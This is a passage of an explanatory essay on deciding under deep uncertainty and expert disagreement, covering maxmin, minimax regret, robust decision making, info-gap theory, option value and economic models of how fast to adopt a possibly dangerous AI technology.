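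The philosophers surveyed in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* also strongly support a rate of 2%, which is popular among economists too. This only weakly corroborates the 2% obtained by minimising regret, because that result depends on the range of rates considered, and the philosophers were answering an ethical question.

The climate calculation is also limited because the model is very simple, its baseline assumes high emissions, and the planner commits to a path at the start and never revises it. The political argument for the method is more persuasive. Suppose different groups believe in different combinations of model and discount rate. Under each group's own beliefs, the chosen policy is worse than the group's favourite by at most the maximum regret. DeCanio and colleagues suggest that people with incompatible views might accept a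 policy on those terms.

The economists Heal and Millner also want a compromise, but they reach it by combining the discount rates. They argue that the discount rate is an ethical matter on which many opinions are legitimate and none deserves priority. In *Discounting under disagreement*, they imagine people who differ in patience and have a planner manage a resource they share. An efficient planner lets the impatient consume more early on and the patient consume more later. The group then behaves like one person whose discount rate falls over time towards the lowest rate in the group.

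The fairness argument does not apply to disputed dates, which are matters of fact. If the event comes in year 5, the expert who expected year 35 was wrong, and fairness to that expert does not justify having prepared late.

### How each rule can fail

Under maxmin, a single expert can determine the decision. Suppose nine experts give the early date a 10% chance and a tenth gives it 50%. With the original losses and equal weights, the pooled chance is 14%, and waiting is much better than building, with an expected loss of 26.9 compared with 47.2. But the worst-case expected loss is 57.5 for waiting and 48 for building, so a maxmin planner builds, and would still do so if the dissenter were one expert in a thousand.

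A planner who minimises regret by expert would wait in this case, because building has a maximum regret of 24.5 and waiting only 17.5. But this rule gives little protection against a single dissenter, since the planner would build if the dissenter said 60%. Minimising regret by date has the opposite fault, because it gives the experts no influence. The planner would build even if all ten experts put the chance of an early event at 1%.

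One remedy is to let some views count for less without excluding them. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) give each possible state a grade between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, the grades need not add up to 1, so a planner can lower one without raising another. If the planner treats each expert's forecast as a state and gives the dissenter's 60% forecast a grade of one half, the regret from waiting counts as 14 instead of 28, and the planner waits.

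Dominitz and Manski test such weighted rules against three requirements. A rule should never favour an action that is at least as bad as another in every state and worse in some. It should ignore states with a grade of zero. And if the planner has chosen the action that is best in some state, raising that state's grade should not change the choice. Weighted minimax regret always meets all three requirements, but weighted maximin often fails the second or third. This is because multiplying positive welfare by a low grade makes it smaller, so a state that should hardly count can become the worst case. The planner must still use judgement to set the grades, so using them only partly avoids the problem of weighting the experts.

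All the experts could also be wrong. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that extends maxmin to probabilities that no expert proposed. The planner considers every probability distribution but penalizes each one more the further it is from the nearest expert's, so distant distributions affect the choice less. A parameter λ sets how much the planner fears that all the experts are wrong.

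For example, suppose building loses 60 whatever happens and the experts give the early date a 20% and a 50% chance. A maxmin planner waits, because the worst-case expected loss of waiting is only 57.5. With λ = 0.01, the planner also considers a chance of about 70%, at which waiting loses about 75. Subtracting a penalty of about 8 for going beyond the experts' range leaves about 66, which is more than 60, so the planner builds. When Ghirri and colleagues apply the rule to climate targets, more fear that all the experts are wrong leads to smaller carbon budgets and less willingness to overshoot them. The evidence does not determine λ, which describes the planner's taste.

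Minimax regret has a different weakness, because the regret of an action depends on which other actions are available. When building loses 60 at either date, its maximum regret by date is 45 and that of waiting is 40, so the planner waits. Suppose an official now proposes a crash programme that would lose 50 if the event came early and 150 if it came late. Its maximum regret is 135, so the planner would not choose it. But because it is the best option for an early event, it raises the maximum regret of waiting to 50. That of building is still 45, so the planner now builds. An official who wanted that result could get it by adding an option that the planner will reject. This would not work under pooling or maxmin, because the planner scores each action separately.

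DeCanio and colleagues largely avoid the problem by measuring regret against the best feasible path of emission cuts instead of the best option on a shortlist. A government choosing among four or five proposals usually can't do that.

Planners who are averse to ambiguity can also find that free information upsets their plans. Suppose both experts put the chance of an early event at 30%. Waiting then loses 40.5 and building 44, so every planner waits. A free report is due next month, and both experts think it is equally likely to be alarming or calm, but they disagree about what it would mean. One thinks an alarming report would raise the chance to 50% and a calm one would lower it to 10%. The other thinks the reverse. (Experts might disagree in this way about a surge of investment, which could come from real progress or from a bubble.)

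Whatever the report contains, the experts will then be at 10% and 50%, and a maxmin planner will build. The planner can foresee this but, on today's figures, would rather wait, and so would give up as much as 3.5 units to avoid seeing a free report. A planner who weighted the two experts equally would stay at 30% and keep waiting, so the report would make no difference. Under smooth ambiguity aversion, the choice depends on the strength of the aversion. With squared losses the planner still narrowly prefers waiting, by 43.9 to 44.2, but with cubed losses the planner builds.

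The usual solution is to choose a complete policy before the report arrives, specifying what to do for each possible result. Manski, following the statistician Abraham Wald, recommends assessing policies this way. Here a maxmin planner would choose to wait whatever the report contains. That policy is hard to keep to, because a minister who reapplies the maxmin rule after reading the report will want to build.

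### The case for a single probability

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person should express all uncertainty as probabilities, think these troubles are avoidable. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, trace the argument to Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. If rationality requires satisfying the axioms, a planner without such a distribution should adopt one.

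Ambiguity-averse people break the *sure-thing principle*, the axiom that if two options give the same result when some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them. Daniel Ellsberg challenged it in 1961 with examples like this one. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the odds for red. But they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", for the same reason. Under the sure-thing principle, adding yellow to both bets should make no difference, but it reverses their preference. Klibanoff and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether these choices are rational, but think many people would stand by them after reflection.

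A Bayesian can add that rules without probabilities often imply them. With two actions and two dates, minimising maximum regret by date always leads to the same choice as giving each date a 50% chance and minimising expected loss. In the example, building has a maximum regret of 35 and waiting has one of 70. With a 50% chance of each date, building's expected loss is lower by 17.5, half the difference between those regrets, so both rules choose building. A planner who says the probabilities are unknown and then minimises maximum regret has acted as if they were equal, and it would be more open to say so and defend the 50% figure.

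The main reply is that Savage's axioms require people to have a probability but don't specify which one. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a couple who enter their details into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The man's estimates run from 25% to 53% and the woman's from 11% to 27%. They could choose one figure, or an average, and act on it consistently. But if the choice is arbitrary, it isn't obvious that basing a serious decision on it is more rational than admitting they don't know the risk. If they had good reasons for the figure, other people should come to accept it too.

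This reply is weaker when the decision does not require an exact probability. To choose between building and waiting, the planner only has to judge whether the 60% expert deserves more than a third of the weight. Many planners could do that with some confidence, though they could not defend a pooled chance of 40% against 38% or 45%. They would have little reason to accept the reversals of maxmin or the padded lists of minimax regret. If a planner can't make that judgment, the alternative rules give a defensible way to choose, but Manski calls such choices "reasonable" and not optimal, because each remaining action is best in some state.

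The choice of rule also matters less when the options are better. If parliament agrees to fund the staged plan after all, that plan beats both building and waiting under all four rules. Its expected loss is 33 under equal weights, its worst-case expected loss is 37, and its maximum regret by date is 15.

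## How does robust decision making find a plan that holds across many futures?

Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* to help planners find better options, which can make the choice of rule matter less. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applied it to decisions whose effects last for decades. Lempert and colleagues start with a plan, use a computer to look for futures in which it would fail, and improve it until the planner can accept the remaining failures. They want a *robust plan*, one that does acceptably well across the plausible futures, though it may not be the best plan for any of them. Analysts usually forecast the future first instead, and then choose the plan that best suits the forecast.

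### The procedure

The analysts first sort what they know into four groups. *Uncertainties* are factors outside the planner's control, such as the year of the event. *Levers* are the actions the planner could take. *Relationships* are the ways levers and uncertainties might produce results, usually represented by a computer model. *Measures* are the standards for judging those results, such as cost or lives lost. People who value different things can each keep their own measure, and the analysts then look for a plan that does well on all of them.

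Next, the computer generates hundreds to millions of futures, each with its own combination of values for the uncertain factors. It then calculates how every plan would do in every future. The analysts can score the results by regret, as in minimax regret, or by a pass mark, such as a budget that the plan must not exceed.

The invented country's case can be worked through by hand. The staged plan loses 45 from an early event if warning comes in time to complete the work. But the warning might not come, in which case the plan would lose 100, as much as waiting does. The table shows each plan's regret, with a repaired version of the staged plan in the last row.

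| Plan | Early event, with warning | Early event, no warning | Late event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Wait | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Staged plan | 15 | 70 | 10 |
| Staged plan with a reserve | 18 | 30 | 13 |

If the government accepts a regret of up to 30, building now exceeds that limit when the event is late, and waiting exceeds it when the event is early. The staged plan exceeds it only when the event comes early and without warning.

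Nobody could spot such a pattern by eye among thousands of futures and a dozen uncertain factors, so *scenario discovery* uses statistical software to find a few simple conditions that pick out the futures in which a plan fails. An example is "the event comes before year 8 and the warning is shorter than two years". Analysts judge the description by its *coverage*, the share of all failures that it includes, and its *density*, the share of included futures in which the plan fails. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. If 160 futures meet the conditions and the plan fails in 120 of them, coverage is 120/200, or 60%, and density is 120/160, or 75%. If the warning limit were raised to four years, 300 futures might meet the conditions, with failures in 180 of them. Coverage would rise to 90%, but density would fall to 60%. Lempert (2016) adds a third aim, that people should be able to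 interpret the description, which favours using few factors.

Once the planner knows where a plan fails, they try to repair it. The invented government could keep a small reserve of equipment. This would add 3 to the staged plan's loss in the other two futures but reduce its loss in an unannounced early event from 100 to 60. The repaired plan passes in all three futures. In a real study, the analysts would run it through the whole set of futures again and look for new weaknesses.

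The last step is to bring in probabilities. The reserve reduces the loss by 40 units in one future and adds 3 units in the others, so it lowers the expected loss if the chance of an unannounced early event is above 3/43, or about 7%. The expert who gives an early event a 20% chance would therefore want the reserve if at least 35% of early events came without warning, and the expert who gives it 60% would want it if at least 12% did. How often warning fails is a narrower question than when the event will happen, and the two experts may find it easier to agree on. The 60% expert would still prefer building now to the repaired plan, because building now has an expected loss 2 to 9 units lower, depending on how often warning fails.

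Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the full cycle on economic development and the global environment, using a simple simulation called Wonderland. They first tested fixed policies, from staying the course to a crash effort, and found none that was robust. They then tried policies that set environmental targets, looked for the futures in which these did worst, and arrived at one with a "safety valve". Under this policy, governments set milestones for the next ten years and adjust their actions each year to reach them, as long as the cost stays within limits. It did well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, on all four of the team's measures. Robust plans often adapt in this way, and coastal planners' adaptive pathways rely on the same idea.

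A group of RAND experts, standing in for people with different opinions, then invented surprises, and the team tested the policy against those too. The policy was still inadequate in some futures. The team described these futures to show decision-makers what bet they would be making by not hedging against them.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust plans with two familiar alternatives, maximising expected utility and following the precautionary principle. In their example, a town beside a clear lake wants to develop, which will add phosphorus to the water. Above some concentration that nobody knows, the lake will turn murky, perhaps permanently. The concentration *X* changes each year according to

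*X*ₜ₊₁ = 0.2*X*ₜ + *b*ₜ + *L*ₜ + *r*

The lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus from one year to the next. The natural inflow is *b* (0.1 on average), and *L* is the town's pollution. The last term, *r*, is zero while the lake is clear and rises to 0.25 once *X* reaches the threshold, because the lake then recycles phosphorus.

If the town releases a steady amount *L* of pollution each year, the concentration in a clear lake settles at (0.1 + *L*)/0.8. Without random variation, the town could release up to 0.62 a year if the threshold were 0.9, but only 0.14 if it were 0.3. If the town crossed a threshold of 0.3, even ending all pollution would not restore the lake, because the natural inflow and the recycling would hold the concentration at about 0.44.

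Evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, with a best estimate of about 0.8. If the town fully trusts this evidence, the plan with the highest expected utility starts pollution at 0.31 and lets it rise. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise that rebuilds the model, compares this plan with a very cautious one that starts at 0.01. If the threshold is 0.9, the cautious plan has a regret of 8, because the town develops less than it could have. If the threshold is 0.3, the first plan has a regret of 293, because the town loses 10 units a year for almost the whole century. The exercise reproduces the main behaviour of the original model but not all its results, so these figures are only a rough guide.

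Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of robustness. Under the first, the planner gives up some of the best possible performance to depend less on the assumptions, and scores each plan by

*V* = *z* × *R*(best estimate) + (1 − *z*) × *R*(worst case)

where *R* is expected regret and *z* is the town's confidence in its best estimate. If a threshold of 0.9 stands for the estimate being right and 0.3 for its being badly wrong, the exercise's figures favour the cautious plan unless *z* is above about 97%. Under the second definition, a robust plan is good enough over a wide range of futures. With a maximum acceptable regret of 12, the cautious plan always passes, and the other fails if the threshold is below 0.6. Under the third, a robust plan keeps options open.

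All three definitions led to similar plans. Lempert and Collins conclude that a robust plan may be better than the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the planner has a wide enough range of options. The range of options matters because there may be no robust plan if, for example, a parliament will fund only everything or nothing.

A Bayesian could object that the town's forecast was simply too narrow. With the same two plans and two thresholds, a town that gave the low threshold even a 3% chance would choose the cautious plan just by minimising expected regret. In practice, though, planners often don't know that their forecast is too narrow. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem with a deeply uncertain threshold response*, studied the lake with several objectives at once and found that the performance of the plan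 with the highest expected utility deteriorated severely.

### How much robustness costs

In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) measured how much a plan gives up to be robust in a larger problem. They looked for the best path of cuts in greenhouse gas emissions when warming might shut down an ocean circulation in the North Atlantic. Their model was a version of DICE, a widely used simulation of the climate and the economy. They varied how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how fast the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, how much damage a shutdown would do, and whether the circulation is sensitive to warming at all. Eleven values for each of the first three factors and two for the last gave them 2,662 equally likely futures.

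One of their rules chooses the path that maximises

β E[*W*] + (1 − β) E[*W*₀.₀₁]

Here E[*W*] is average welfare over all the futures, and E[*W*₀.₀₁] is average welfare over the worst 1% of them. The weight β is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. A planner with β = 1 maximises expected utility, and one with β = 0 looks only at the worst 1%.

On a scale where 0 and 100 are the worst and best results of doing nothing about emissions, the plans' overall averages ranged only from 86 to 89. Their averages for the worst 1% of futures varied much more, from about 45 to 65. Giving the worst cases a weight of only 20% raised their average to about 62. Among the plans that gave the worst cases the most weight, small further improvements in those cases required relatively large drops in the overall average, so even a cautious planner might choose a lower weight.

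A planner who maximised expected utility would cut emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. One who cared only about the worst 1% of cases would cut them by more than 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100. The first plan did best if the climate turned out to be insensitive to carbon dioxide, and worst if it was very sensitive.

This rule still depends on the probabilities that the planner doubts, since they determine which futures count as the worst 1%. McInerney and colleagues also leave the decision-maker to choose how much weight the worst cases should get, because they regard it as a value judgement.

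The original robust decision making procedure needs a list of promising plans to start from. Later versions use search algorithms to generate that list. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compared three such versions on the lake problem. The more a version considered robustness during the search, the better its plans did across many futures and the worse they did in individual reference scenarios. Adaptive plans were more robust, but they did not reduce this tradeoff.

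### Info-gap theory

*Info-gap theory*, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also looks for plans that are good enough despite severe uncertainty. The planner starts from a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before each plan stopped meeting the pass mark:

α̂(*q*) = the largest α for which *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in *U*(α, *û*)

In this formula, *û* is the best estimate of an uncertain quantity *u*, and *U*(α, *û*) is the set of values within a distance α of *û*. *R*(*q*, *u*) is the performance of plan *q*, and *r* is the minimum acceptable performance. The planner prefers the plan with the largest α̂ and needs no probabilities for *u*.

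Suppose the invented government can only build or wait, and its best estimate is a 20% chance of an early event. It wants an expected loss of no more than 48. Waiting meets this standard until the chance reaches about 39%, so it still does if the estimate is about 19 points too low. Building fails if the chance is below 10%, so it meets the standard only if the estimate is no more than 10 points too high. Info-gap theory therefore favours waiting, which tolerates a larger error in the estimate. But building meets the standard over a wider range of probabilities, from 10% to 100%, while waiting meets it only up to about 39%.

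The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich makes this criticism of the theory in general. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he argues that if the estimate is little better than a wild guess, the truth is no more likely to be near it than far from it, so a plan that is safe near the estimate may fail over most of the possible range. A defender can reply that a best estimate usually contains some information. Jim Hall, who has applied the theory to environmental problems, assumed in one paper that the true value is somewhat clustered around the estimate. But as Sniedovich points out, Ben-Haim's theory contains no such assumption, and adding it makes the uncertainty less severe than the theory is supposed to handle.

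Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied info-gap theory and robust decision making to the same choice of emission paths and reached similar but not identical recommendations. The methods differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities. Reviewing a draft, Sniedovich objected that the uncertain factors had only 2,662 possible combinations, so the group could have checked all of them instead of searching outwards from an estimate. The similar results don't answer this objection, because searching near an estimate can lead to good recommendations in one problem and bad ones in another.

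The objection is especially serious when experts disagree about dates by decades, because there is then no single best estimate to start from.

### A water plan in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, east of Los Angeles, was an early user of robust decision making. According to Lempert, it served 800,000 people and might have to serve another 300,000 by 2025. Groundwater provided 56% of its supply, imports 32% and recycled water 1%. The agency had a long-term plan from 2005, but the region's future climate could make both local water and imports less reliable.

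The uncertainties in RAND's analysis included climate change and the agency's own planning assumptions. The levers were the measures in the 2005 plan and in nine adaptive alternatives. The team represented the relationships with a month-by-month model of supply and demand, and judged the plans by whether they could meet demand at an acceptable cost. The 2005 plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the climate became drier, less rain reached the groundwater, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. The agency could then consider which measures to bring forward and which to hold back until those conditions began to appear. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes the workshops RAND held with the agency's managers.

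RAND reports that the analysis proved very helpful to the agency, but this is the analysts' own judgment and doesn't show what the agency would have done without them. Repeated use by a larger agency is somewhat better evidence. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, Metropolitan has used methods of this kind to test its long-term plans since 2010. Metropolitan also paid for a RAND study, completed in early 2020, and RAND used the findings to outline a way to monitor conditions and adapt the plan. RAND also contributed to the 2012 Colorado River Basin Study, which looked 50 years ahead, according to Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*.

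These cases show that water agencies find the method useful enough to keep paying for it, but not that the agencies suffered fewer shortages or wasted less money as a result. To find that out, someone would have to compare similar agencies that planned with and without the method, probably over several decades.

### Ranges, counts and missing futures

Whether a plan holds in every future depends on who sets the ranges. In the lake exercise, the plan with the highest expected utility fails only if the threshold is below 0.6. If the town's scientists had ruled out such low values, the plan would have passed in every future. An official who wanted that plan could get it approved by arguing for a narrower range, without mentioning a probability.

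Practitioners can reply that ranges are easier to agree on than probabilities, because a wide range can include everybody's view. But a wide range isn't neutral either. If the planner requires a plan to succeed in every future in the range, one extreme opinion can rule out most plans, much as a lone dissenter can decide the outcome under maxmin.

Counting futures can also introduce probabilities unnoticed. Suppose a technology needs 35 units of progress, and analysts think it will arrive between year 5 and year 35. If they spread their futures evenly over those dates, the technology arrives before year 10 in 17% of them. If they spread them evenly over the speed of progress, from 1 to 7 units a year, the range of dates is the same, but the technology arrives before year 10 in 58% of them. A plan that fails only if the technology arrives before year 10 therefore looks fairly safe in the first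 set and poor in the second, although the analysts have learned nothing new about the technology. The density of a scenario also depends on how they spread the futures.

The number of forecasts on each side may influence even a planner who avoids calculating percentages. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, tested how people use several forecasts at once. Participants gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best when the forecasts were evenly spread, but sometimes discounted the outlier when most were clustered near one end.

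One solution is to use the set of futures only to search for weaknesses, then calculate how probable they would have to be to change the decision, as with the 7% for the reserve. Another is to keep each expert's beliefs separate.

*Low carbon energy RD portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* (2022) combines several studies of expert opinion with several models of climate damage and looks for research budgets that suit all of them. Under an ambitious climate policy, high research spending on solar power and bioelectricity was robust under every set of beliefs, but the right amount to spend on nuclear research depended heavily on which model was correct. A government with such a policy could therefore fund solar and bioelectricity research while experts still disagreed about nuclear.

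Practitioners also say that critics expect the wrong thing from the method. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents it as a way to help people work together and find compromises, not to tell them what to do. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and that the aim should be better decisions. This fairly answers the complaint that the method does not produce a single best plan. But people who use it to understand their choices still need the simulated futures to include the ones that matter.

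A model can leave out surprises without anybody noticing. In an earlier version of DICE, adding the possible shutdown of the Atlantic circulation made larger emission cuts worthwhile. When McInerney and colleagues added the same threshold to the 2007 version, using single best estimates for the uncertain factors, it made no difference. The newer version projected lower carbon dioxide concentrations, so the simulated climate never crossed the threshold in the period they studied. Inventing surprises, as the RAND group did in 2003, helps only with those that someone in the group can imagine.

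For AGI, the relationships between policies and outcomes are probably a bigger problem than the dates. An analyst can easily vary the arrival year from 2027 to 2100, but nobody has a tested model of how much harm a licensing law or an inspectorate would prevent in each case. A plan that relies on such measures might pass in every simulated future because the analyst made an optimistic assumption about how well inspectors can do their job.

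## When does it pay to wait, and when does waiting lose the choice?

The staged plan does well in the invented example partly because it leaves the expensive work until later. With a 40% chance of an early event, its expected loss is 33, compared with 42 for building now, the better of the two outright commitments. Flexibility therefore reduces the expected loss by 9. The reduction is only 3 if the chance is 20% and 1 if it is 60%, because one of the commitments is then nearly as good as the staged plan. It is largest, about 12, when the chance is one in three, because building now and waiting then have the same expected loss.

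Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open *option value*. A planner gets it only by learning something before the choice disappears. Models of AI policy can lead to opposite conclusions because their assumptions about that learning differ.

### A choice that cannot be undone

The OECD describes this idea as the value of the information a planner gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and from work by the economist Claude Henry, both published in 1974.

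Suppose a government can flood a wild valley for a reservoir now, or decide in ten years. Flooding the valley can't be undone. The reservoir would be worth 3 in the first decade and 12 afterwards. The intact valley would be worth nothing in the first decade. After that, there is an equal chance that it would be worth 20, because it turns out to shelter important species, or nothing, because it doesn't.

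Flooding the valley now is worth 15. If the government expects to learn nothing, leaving the valley alone for a decade is worth only 12, since it would then flood it anyway. But if a survey will show what lives there, the government can keep the valley when it is worth 20 and flood it otherwise. Leaving it alone is then worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 12 = 16, which is more than flooding now. The option value is 16 − 12 = 4, which exceeds the 3 in lost income. Waiting is better even if the government doesn't dislike risk, since the calculation only compares averages.

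The survey adds 4 to the value of leaving the valley alone, but it improves the government's best result by only 1, from 15 to 16. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes these two quantities, and only the second, the gain of 1, is the value of the information to the whole decision.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original argument assumes "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anybody develops the land. This is reasonable for a survey of a valley, but it may be wrong for a new technology if people discover its harms only by using it.

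### How good must a project be?

In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck consider a firm that can invest whenever it likes but can't get its money back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how their option value relates to the earlier one. Theirs takes account of what the firm loses by waiting, so in the valley it would be 1. Their rule is to invest when

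*V* ≥ β/(β − 1) × *I*

*V* is the present value of the finished project and *I* is its cost. β is a number greater than 1 that solves

½σ²β(β − 1) + (*r* − δ)β − *r* = 0

Here *r* is the interest rate. The payout rate δ is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. The firm gives up this income while it waits. The volatility σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates from year to year.

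If the interest and payout rates are both 4%, the middle term disappears. With a volatility of 20%, the equation becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. A project worth 1.5 times its cost would make money on average, but the firm does better by waiting to see whether the project's value falls. At a volatility of 40%, the project would have to be worth 3.7 times its cost.

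This assumes that the opportunity lasts forever. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance of vanishing each year, but that finished projects are unaffected. The last term of the equation becomes *r* + 0.10, β rises to about 3.19, and the required multiple falls to about 1.46.

| Yearly chance that the opportunity vanishes | Required value as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| 2% | 1.77 |
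| 5% | 1.60 |
| 10% | 1.46 |
| 20% | 1.33 |

A safeguard that has to be in place before AGI arrives can't be put off indefinitely. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% a year, it has an even chance of arriving within about seven years. If the chance is 2% a year, that takes about 35 years. An expert with the first forecast would start now on a safeguard worth at least 1.46 times its cost, while an expert with the second would require 1.77 times. Both would start now on a safeguard worth twice its cost, and both would put off one worth 1.3 times its cost. They would disagree only about safeguards worth between 1.46 and 1.77 times their cost.

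The rule fits public safeguards only loosely. It assumes the finished project earns a steady income, but a safeguard may be worth very little until the event happens, and nobody can observe how much its value fluctuates. The exact multiples matter less than the general result that a nearer deadline weakens the case for waiting.

### Inaction can be irreversible too

Waiting keeps both options open in the valley, but often it doesn't. A country that builds wind farms to limit climate change can't recover the money if the threat turns out to be mild. But if it delays, carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, and much of it stays for centuries. Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) and later work by Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain consider both problems together. The unrecoverable money is a reason to spend less until more is known, while the accumulated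 emissions are a reason to spend more.

So an action's being irreversible is not enough reason to postpone it. The planner has to compare the two possible mistakes and ask how far each could be repaired. In the invented example, waiting is not the cautious choice, because needless delay has a regret of 70 and needless building a regret of 35.

The value of flexibility also depends on whether a mistake can be partly undone. If the government could recover 25 units by selling equipment it didn't need, building now would lose 30 units from an early event and 25 from a late one. The staged plan loses 45 and 25, so its flexibility would have no value.

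### The news has to come in time

For waiting to pay, the planner must expect to learn something that could change the decision. The news must also come before the event, and early enough to act on:

date of the news + lead time ≤ date of the event

If protection takes three years to build and the event comes in year 5, a warning in year 4 comes too late. But if the government has already finished the design and passed the laws, so that only a year of construction remains, the same warning comes just in time. Reserve vaccine capacity similarly shortens the time needed to prepare for a pandemic.

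The 9 units gained from flexibility depend on this. An early event without warning costs the staged plan 100 instead of 45, so if *q* is the chance of a timely warning before an early event, the plan's expected loss is

0.4 × [45*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] + 0.6 × 25 = 55 − 22*q*

Building now loses 42, so the staged plan is better only if *q* is above about 59%. The version with a small reserve of equipment has an expected loss of 40.8 even if warning never comes, slightly less than building now.

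### Piloting before committing to AI

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. AI improves by an uncertain amount between the first and second dates, and the company's income at each date is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI. Deployment costs 2, which the company can't recover. A company that deploys at once earns income at both dates, but its system, designed around today's models, captures only part of the later improvement. A company that waits can decide at the second date, when it knows how good AI has become.

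The pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing, but it raises the company's skill from 0.8 to 1.2, which makes later deployment profitable in many more cases. A company that ran a pilot would need AI quality to rise from 1 today to only about 1.7 before deploying, compared with 2.5 if it had only waited.

If the expected quality at the second date is 1.8 and a system installed today would capture 20% of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014, and deploying now loses 0.098. If the system would capture 80% of the improvement, deploying now is best, at 0.358. Faster progress can strengthen the case for delay. If the expected quality rises to 2.4 and the installed system would still capture 20%, the pilot's value rises to 0.726, but the value of deploying now rises only to 0.016.

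These results depend on how much the pilot teaches, which the model treats as known in advance. In the first case, the company could pay up to about 0.22 for the pilot and still prefer it to waiting. But a pilot that taught nothing would be worse than waiting by its full cost. Tewari acknowledges that real pilots teach an uncertain amount, and presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates. (Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.)

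In the basic model, the company can also always deploy at the second date. In an extension, Tewari subtracts a cost of late entry from the values of piloting and waiting, because competitors may take the customers. This favours earlier deployment, just as the risk of losing the opportunity lowers Dixit and Pindyck's multiple.

### Adopting a risky technology slowly

In Tewari's model, a company that deploys too early harms only itself, but Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that might harm everyone. It speeds up economic growth but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, such as mass disinformation or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If it does, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and each of them suffers damage worth one to five times its output.

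Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming. If μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, it changes according to

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ)

The learning rate λ is 0.05, so if the technology is dangerous, the danger becomes apparent after 20 years on average. After 20 years with no sign of danger, the probability that the technology is dangerous has fallen from 20% to about 8%. The best policy is to let the safest sectors adopt it first and the others follow as confidence in its safety grows. Full adoption takes a little over 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

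In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume the damage grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of everything the technology will eventually provide. When they assume small damages instead, faster growth speeds up adoption.

They chose the learning rate for illustration, and it has a large effect. Putting other values into their formula gives these times to full adoption:

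| Average time for a dangerous technology to reveal itself | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years (λ = 0.02) | 51 years | 90 years |
| 20 years (λ = 0.05) | 43 years | 59 years |
| 5 years (λ = 0.2) | 21 years | 25 years |

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, so the more widely they adopt AI, the more likely they are to find out whether it is harmful.

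For example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 3 in each if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below one in three. Now suppose the chance of harm is 45%. Full adoption loses 0.35 on average in the first period, but society learns whether AI is safe. If it is, society can keep the benefit in the second period, which adds an expected 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50. This gain exceeds the first-period loss, so adoption is worthwhile, provided society can abandon AI if it proves harmful.

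If society can't abandon the technology, the best choice in Gans's model is not to adopt it at all. But at a 30% chance of harm, the best choice is full adoption if it is reversible and about 59% adoption if it is not. The two papers therefore support slow adoption for a danger that researchers can study in a laboratory and society can't undo, and wider adoption for one that appears only in use and is easy to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, and leave this for future work.

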